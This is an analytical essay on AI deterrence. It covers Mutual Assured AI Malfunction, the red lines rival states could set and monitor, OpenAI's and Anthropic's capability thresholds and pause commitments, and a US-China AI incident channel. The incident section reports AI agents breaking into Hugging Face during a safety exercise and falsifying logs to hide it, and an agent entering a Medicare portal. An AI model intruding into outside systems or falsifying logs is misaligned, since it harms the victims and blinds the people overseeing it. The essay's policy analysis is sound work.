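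A practical compromise for the agent guarding the power company would be to keep its model private but put a short, public program between the model and any response. The model would judge whether traffic was hostile, and the program would determine the response. An outside inspector could confirm that the company was running the published program. This would make the response exact and checkable, but not the judgement that triggers it. Someone would still have to decide whether copying a map of the breakers was hostile, whereas every move in the Prisoner's Dilemma is plainly cooperation or defection.

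If the model wrongly judges 5 percent of harmless visits to be hostile, a public rule modelled on grim trigger would permanently cut off an innocent network after 20 visits on average. A rule modelled on tit-for-tat would restore access after the next visit the model judged harmless. Random forgiveness helps when mistakes are independent, as in the calculations above. It helps much less if the model misreads the same backup program every night, because the company would forgive a third of the false alarms and punish the rest until someone corrected the model.

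## The threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

It is especially hard to judge whether building an AI system is a hostile act, because a developer could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions or to train a model that upsets the military balance. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it could upset that balance. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

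The argument begins with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. That state might develop weapons nobody else could resist, or disable a rival's nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, every other state would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason not to attempt the project.

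The challenger here is the state whose project is nearing superintelligence. The defender is the state that threatens to disable the project, even though it would attack first. The United States and China would each play both roles. Warning a state not to start a project would be deterrence, and demanding that it shut one down would be compellence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the defender's options on an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with a model's training, openly launch cyberattacks, or strike data centres and their power supply. At the top of the ladder, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, they want rivals to explain their ladders to each other, build data centres far from towns, and develop inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial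 one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation. They hope the arrangement would last some years, until states can verify each other's conduct more reliably.

### Choosing the forbidden act

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes sabotaging "destabilizing AI projects" but, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, doesn't define the term precisely. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier. Hendrycks later gave a clearer example of a red line: thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He calls this an intelligence recursion because each generation of AI would design the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. They agree that a threat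 tied to a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across many tasks) would not shape a rival's expectations.

If a defender reads "fully autonomous" strictly, a company hasn't crossed the line when AI systems do 99 percent of its research and a few people approve the experiments, though it may gain almost as much as one that has. MIRI expects the help that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly, which suits salami tactics. A line at recursion also comes very late, when the challenger might already have most of what it needs.

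A defender could forbid something else, but each alternative has its own gaps:

| Forbidden act | What a rival might observe | How a developer could stay within the line | Harmless work it might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with more than a set amount of computing | Chips, buildings and power use | Better algorithms or several smaller runs | A large commercial model |
| Fully automating AI research | Internal records and how staff spend their time | Keep a few people involved | Heavy use of coding agents |
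| Building a model with a dangerous capability, such as expert virology | Test results, if the developer shares them | Avoid the test, or hide the result | Medical research |

The amount of computing used to train a model is a loose guide to what the model can do, although it looks the easiest thing to measure. In October 2023 an American executive order set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). If the United States and China had agreed that exceeding this figure would justify sabotage, the V3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 would have stayed below it. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per piece, so the training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,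 which is about a thirtieth of the limit.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it the following month. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). R1 was nowhere near superintelligence, so the limit would not have let a dangerous project through, but it would have given no warning of an advance that shook financial markets.

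A fixed limit also becomes looser as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations in October 2026 achieves what would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ three years earlier. To keep restricting the same ability, the two governments would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵, and some developers that had respected the old limit would exceed the new one.

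MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments can observe factories and large buildings more easily than research, and they would have far more time to respond if the line were crossed. But such a line would also delay useful AI, which makes it much harder for governments to accept.

### What a rival could see

Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough to apply any of these thresholds, because new algorithms can matter as much as chips and many laboratories work at several sites. A state might also spread false information to make its projects look weaker than they are. Spies who check on a rival's progress could also steal its methods, and the rival cannot easily tell which they came for.

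Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a state watches 20 large data centres, one of which is running a recursion. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising the dangerous centre and a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the 19 harmless ones. On average, they will flag 0.9 dangerous centres and 1.9 harmless ones, so about a third of their alarms will be real.

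Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, which would help them detect when a rival crosses a red line. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect, and it can't detect one without the inspections that the threat is meant to secure.

Spying may offer a partial way out of this circularity. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so a defender could start with a rough picture of a rival's project and bargain for a better one. But this would favour whichever side spies better. Arnold thinks that is China, because its closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate. American officials would then have to threaten sabotage on weaker evidence than their Chinese counterparts.

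### Would sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months.

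MIRI is more sceptical that sabotage would stop a project. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved version if someone interferes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay draws on, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but nothing the players tried, including physical strikes, halted AI development.

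Cutting off the electricity may not work quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped control in their own country. It reports two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A foreign attacker would face the same backup systems, though it could also try to damage them.

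A delay might still be enough to prevent dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage had delayed the Americans by six months, China could have caught up. But China would have had to stop as well, or the Americans would have had the same reason to sabotage its projects. Recursive self-improvement would also leave less margin for error in the timing, since a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in ability.

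Researchers at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. This objection is strong for a project already under way, but weaker for one that hasn't started, because a state that never builds the data centres keeps the billions they would have cost. To deter a state whose project is under way, its rival would have to threaten some further punishment, and MIRI warns that this means attacking non-AI targets or risking a wider war.

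Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A determined challenger would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose slower methods that are less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused every demand for inspection, its rivals would at least learn something about its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but it is much more modest than the original promise that no state would dare to seek dominance.

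### Striking early, and who decides

A defender may also have to act before it knows whether a rival's project is dangerous. Suppose it would lose 100 units if the rival became dominant and an average of 20 if it attacked, counting the risk of retaliation. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of removing the danger, it is worthwhile when the chance that the project will bring dominance exceeds 25 percent (0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20). If the rival is moving its computers underground and an attack next year would have only a 30 percent chance of success, that threshold rises to 67 percent. A defender that puts the chance of dominance at 40 percent therefore has a reason to attack now, even though it might learn within a year that the project is harmless.

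Protecting a project makes it harder to attack, but the months when a rival is building that protection may be the most dangerous. Good protection against cyberattack could also leave the state threatening sabotage with only its most violent options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

Michael Mazarr, who worked on the Army deterrence study, and two RAND colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because Mutual Assured Destruction rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas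 MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable to one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards conflict even without their proposal, and that a known escalation ladder gives both sides chances to stop. They are right that the race itself causes the fear. But a government that announces a policy of sabotage also tells its rivals that it is preparing to attack them, and they will plan for that.

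Researchers also disagree about how much time the defender would have. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the policy researcher David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, but they say most projections range from months to years. A government with months to act could start with small responses and negotiate, while one with only days would be tempted to prepare an automatic response, which a false alarm could trigger.

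Nobody has settled who would declare that a red line had been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja refer simply to states. In the United States, a private company would probably be the one to cross it, so a Chinese warning to Washington would work only if the government knew what the company was doing and could stop it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. They might be slow to approve an attack that, according to the theory, they should want.

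Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the few people to estimate the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance that China would then act to prevent this. If China did act, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months.

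That description doesn't match his definitions. He counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by six months, so the first two steps alone give a 42 percent chance of such a delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. His definition also leaves out the outcome deterrence aims for, in which the threat works and China never has to attack.

### A published limit or an unstated one

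Hendrycks and Khoja want states to combine precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing talks. As an example of useful ambiguity, they cite American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said how destructive the attack would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, though that alone doesn't show that the threat worked.

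Wildeford and Delaney, however, conclude from the same American policy that China might be risking nuclear war if it sabotaged an American AI project through a cyberattack. If the vague American threat does deter attacks on the grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less believable.

A published computing limit would encourage developers to work just below it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ and then improve it with techniques that might not count toward the limit. An unstated limit avoids this problem, but developers can cross it unintentionally and be punished. Suppose a defender privately decides to act at 5 × 10²⁵, and a foreign company that regards the old American reporting threshold as the level of concern trains a commercial model with 6 × 10²⁵. The defender would then attack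 the company for work that the company thought was well within the limit.

This makes ambiguity riskier for AI than for Taiwan. China knows that the United States wants to prevent an invasion, but a company building a data centre for its customers may not realise that a foreign government sees the data centre as a bid for dominance, and so may see no reason to be cautious.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour. But a court applies such a word after hearing both sides, and the loser can usually appeal. A state that sabotages a foreign project would interpret its own threat, probably in secret, and could not undo the damage if it was wrong.

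They suggest that small early attacks could show a rival that it had crossed a line. For that to work, the rival would have to know who had attacked it and why. Elsewhere in the same essay, they say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. Fear of an untraceable attack might make a state more careful, but after a covert attack its engineers might see only a failed training run and look for a software fault.

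Making a clear demand but leaving the response open arguably helped Kennedy in 1962, and it would be safer here too. Developers would know what to avoid, and the defender could still begin with a diplomatic protest. However, the defender would have to draw the line early enough that it could tolerate work right up to that point.

### The idea in 2026

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have announced a policy of MAIM. Mazarr finds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect the sudden loss of power that would justify it. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would give one side complete control. If he is right, states have less reason to attack, but a rival could more easily cross any line they drew in small steps. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for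 Deterrence*, treats the proposal as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

President Trump has shown no interest in mutual limits. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. His answer describes the race that MAIM should discourage, though he wasn't talking about sabotage.

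Sabotage has nevertheless entered policy discussion in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. As quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists physical infiltration and cyberattacks before missiles and bombs, which he calls the final and most dangerous option. The headline makes this sound more like a recommendation than the quoted passages do. Stokes has also said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The threshold in his scenario is AGI, a term that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too empty to support a threat.

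TechRadar also reports that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres. Those strikes show that a state at war may attack data centres, but they provide little evidence of how a nuclear power would react to a peacetime attack on its AI industry.

Others want governments to agree on limits instead of enforcing their own. Before the September summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, called for "hard red lines" that would impose strict containment on AI models able to improve themselves, but it didn't specify how much self-improvement would trigger containment. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* goes further and asks for an international ban, which no one could enforce without a testable definition of superintelligence.

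Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and the pledges would be backed by better intelligence, continued investment and data centres that can survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's plan and MAIM would be hard to combine. If the United States moved its AI computers into hardened, dispersed sites under Mazarr's plan, a Chinese government that believed in MAIM could see the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance.

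## Developers' published thresholds and what happened when they were reached

A government would have less reason to sabotage a foreign AI project if it trusted the developer to stop at a dangerous point. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published thresholds at which they promise to hold back, and in 2026 several of these promises came under pressure. Most of the thresholds depend on what the developer's own model can do, and some depend on how rival developers behave. Anthropic has also set red lines for its customers.

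### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are.

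Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. These definitions are far more exact than "an attack on the grid", but they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders weighs the test results and other evidence, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a case warrants it.

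Astra was the first model that OpenAI treated as potentially Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level. As a precaution, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were already good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would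 get the most advanced cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed a warning that the safeguards might also interrupt harmless work, a fairly minor kind of false trigger.

The threshold does not explain all of this delay, because OpenAI tied the two-week pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The clearer effects of the threshold were the partial pause of 7 August and a new rule that OpenAI must monitor every use of Astra with tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

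OpenAI seems to have complied with the wording of its framework, which required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards for a Critical model. But OpenAI itself wrote the safeguards, judged them sufficient and decided when to resume, all within a few weeks. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version in time.

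Outsiders could check only parts of the assessment. For instance, the software's maintainers could confirm the two unknown flaws that Astra found during one test, once OpenAI had reported them. A rival could infer that reaching Critical delays a release by some weeks and brings some restrictions, but doesn't prevent it. The warning also advertised to rivals that OpenAI had built a system that was exceptionally good at hacking.

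OpenAI held back again that September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. That autumn it also withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company tied neither decision to a new capability level, so a rival could not have predicted them from the published thresholds.

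### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a stronger promise. Under it, the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and the commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

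The response was clear, but Anthropic kept adjusting the conditions for it. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, mainly that the original rules were stricter than the danger justified. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is changing its rules because it has learned something or to accommodate its next model. Israel's successive red lines on Iran raised the same doubt.

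Anthropic removed the promise itself on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing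 ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its promise to pause before a reckless rival had tested it. Competition was also foreseeable, since a promise to pause is only worth making if there is some pressure not to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Others dispute that the commitments were ever binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not back out of, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replies that employees had told him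 more than a dozen times that Anthropic was bound in this way.

In Schelling's terms, Anthropic had never committed itself irrevocably. Its board could approve a new version of the policy at any time, so the only deterrent was the damage to the company's reputation from breaking a public promise. A rival that had read the policy's amendment rules would have discounted the promise from the start.

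Anthropic has still paused training since dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Something else may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. Without the promise, outsiders can no longer tell when the next pause is due.

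Anthropic still publishes capability thresholds. Its models would cross the one for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would also cross it if AI progress reached twice its fastest sustained earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI. Although this resembles the second condition, it does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR measured a narrower kind of progress against a different baseline. Anthropic had conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

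### Promises that depend on a rival

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this type in its Charter of 2018, which pledged to help a careful rival that was about to succeed. Later commitments from both companies are more guarded:

| Commitment | Condition | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first | "Stop competing with and start assisting" it |
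| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |

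The Charter's trigger was the vaguest. Its example of being close was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would have had to make that forecast about a competitor. No rival could have counted on the promised help, and OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for common safety standards but also held that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally". It did not mention the Charter's promise to help a rival.

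Under the clause in the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a rival's conduct can only loosen OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says only that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, so the adjustment is not automatic. OpenAI (2026) stated in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its safety work, and the company does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

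OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far it can lower them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless company releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, and so could any other developer with the same clause, but none could drop to 3. The least careful company would still have set the standard for everyone else.

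Anthropic's two conditions should tighten its conduct, but they will rarely apply. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but Amodei said in November that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five will is only 33 percent. In a close race with at least one rival about which it lacks strong evidence, which is roughly the present situation, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It added those words in April 2026 and described the change as mostly a clarification.

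The two companies also treat missing information differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic is bound to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, only OpenAI's clause requires restraint. Developers normally seem to lack this information. In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

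### Mutual restraint or a shared retreat

A simple game shows how conditional promises can lead developers either to wait for better safeguards or to race ahead. Two developers each choose one of these options. If both wait, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer that is sure its rival will wait does best by waiting too, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

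A developer cannot be sure that its rival will wait. If it puts the probability at p, waiting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so waiting is better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers that put the probability at 70 percent will both wait and see their trust confirmed, while two that put it at 60 percent will both race and see their suspicion confirmed. If each had promised to wait provided the other did, neither would have broken its promise in either case.

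Small changes in what developers believe about each other can therefore have large effects. When Anthropic withdrew its promise in February, it may have made other developers less confident that anyone would wait, even if its own behaviour did not change. A delay that others can verify makes them more confident.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is optimistic about the second process and argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". The process also seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to copy than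 a delay of several months.

Both companies now want more than voluntary promises. Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own. OpenAI suggests common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own progress on that measure. A shared number would help rivals compare their models, but like a computing limit, it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If a government enforced either rule, it would remove most of the guesswork about p, because each developer could expect the others to wait.

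### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and for some kinds of surveillance led to a more open conflict with a customer, the US defence department. Rivals, meanwhile, signed broader agreements with the department. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported in February 2026, just as the company was dropping its promise to pause, that Amodei was about to discuss the limits with defence officials. The talks did not settle the matter, and the department later blacklisted the company. In late October, a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* said that Anthropic had expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, "despite Pentagon blacklist".

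The line would have been hard to enforce quietly. People disagree about how much human control keeps a weapon from being autonomous, and a supplier can't easily see what a military customer does on secret networks. Anthropic's main sanction was to refuse or withdraw its service, which matters less to a customer that can turn to a competitor. The department could also punish the company for drawing the line.

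Stating the limits openly probably intensified the dispute. Once they were public, Anthropic could not drop them without suggesting that its other limits were also negotiable, and if the department accepted them, it would appear to be letting a supplier restrict its operations. Vaguer terms might have let each side read the contract its own way, but only until the first disputed use, perhaps in the middle of a military operation. Stating the limits openly may therefore have made the dispute happen earlier, at a safer time, rather than caused it.

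Rivals could learn from the dispute that accepting broader terms wins military business, but less about how firm Anthropic's other promises are. In the same month, the company kept a limit that put it at risk of losing a government customer and dropped one that might have made it fall behind competitors, so its decision on either would have been a poor guide to its decision on the other.

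## The US-China incident channel and how misreading could be prevented

A published threshold may show when a developer intends to hold back, but it doesn't help a government find out who sent an unknown agent into its systems. In 2026, AI agents under test or in training entered outside systems without permission, and two of these cases show how long it can take to identify the source.

From 11 to 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. Voice of America repeated a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In the other case, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but nobody told the Australian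 government until 10 September, 84 days later.

Neither victim was a rival state. But suppose the July agents had broken into a Chinese government network, and China had a published rule to disable the servers behind any intrusion that Washington did not explain within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started with the disclosure on 16 July, they would have ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. American officials could have truthfully said that they had ordered nothing, but they could not have said who was responsible, and the falsified logs might have misled Chinese investigators. Under its rule, China would have disabled the servers in response to an accident.

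On the Medicare timetable, the same rule would have had no effect at first if the defender had not noticed the intrusion. The danger would have come later, if the defender's government found two-month-old traces of a foreign agent and had heard nothing from the country it came from. That government could easily conclude that the silence was deliberate.

Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". A text from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents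 for intentional escalation.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no concrete outcome in the public record of that meeting. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls the two-year gap remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

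The proposal for a warning mechanism came from the American side. It dates from September, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Each government then published its own version of what the two leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

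| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two versions probably mean the same thing. But a reader who took the term in its usual sense could conclude that the American version doesn't cover today's agents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China kept "AI" in its own text, although its foreign ministry had earlier said it respected the American wording, as Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* notes.

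A narrow warning line is also closer to what Washington wanted than to the broad, UN-led system Beijing has long favoured. When a reporter raised this with the Chinese foreign ministry, its spokesman repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum and added that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

Lonergan describes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their forces. It has no enforcement or verification and doesn't restrain AI development on either side, which may be why both leaders could accept it. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to its rival, a position that allows an incident channel but leaves little room for inspection.

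Bessent described the channel in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were establishing a direct line for promptly warning each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models. Taken literally, that leaves a gap if a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented American servers, because each government might expect the other to send the warning.

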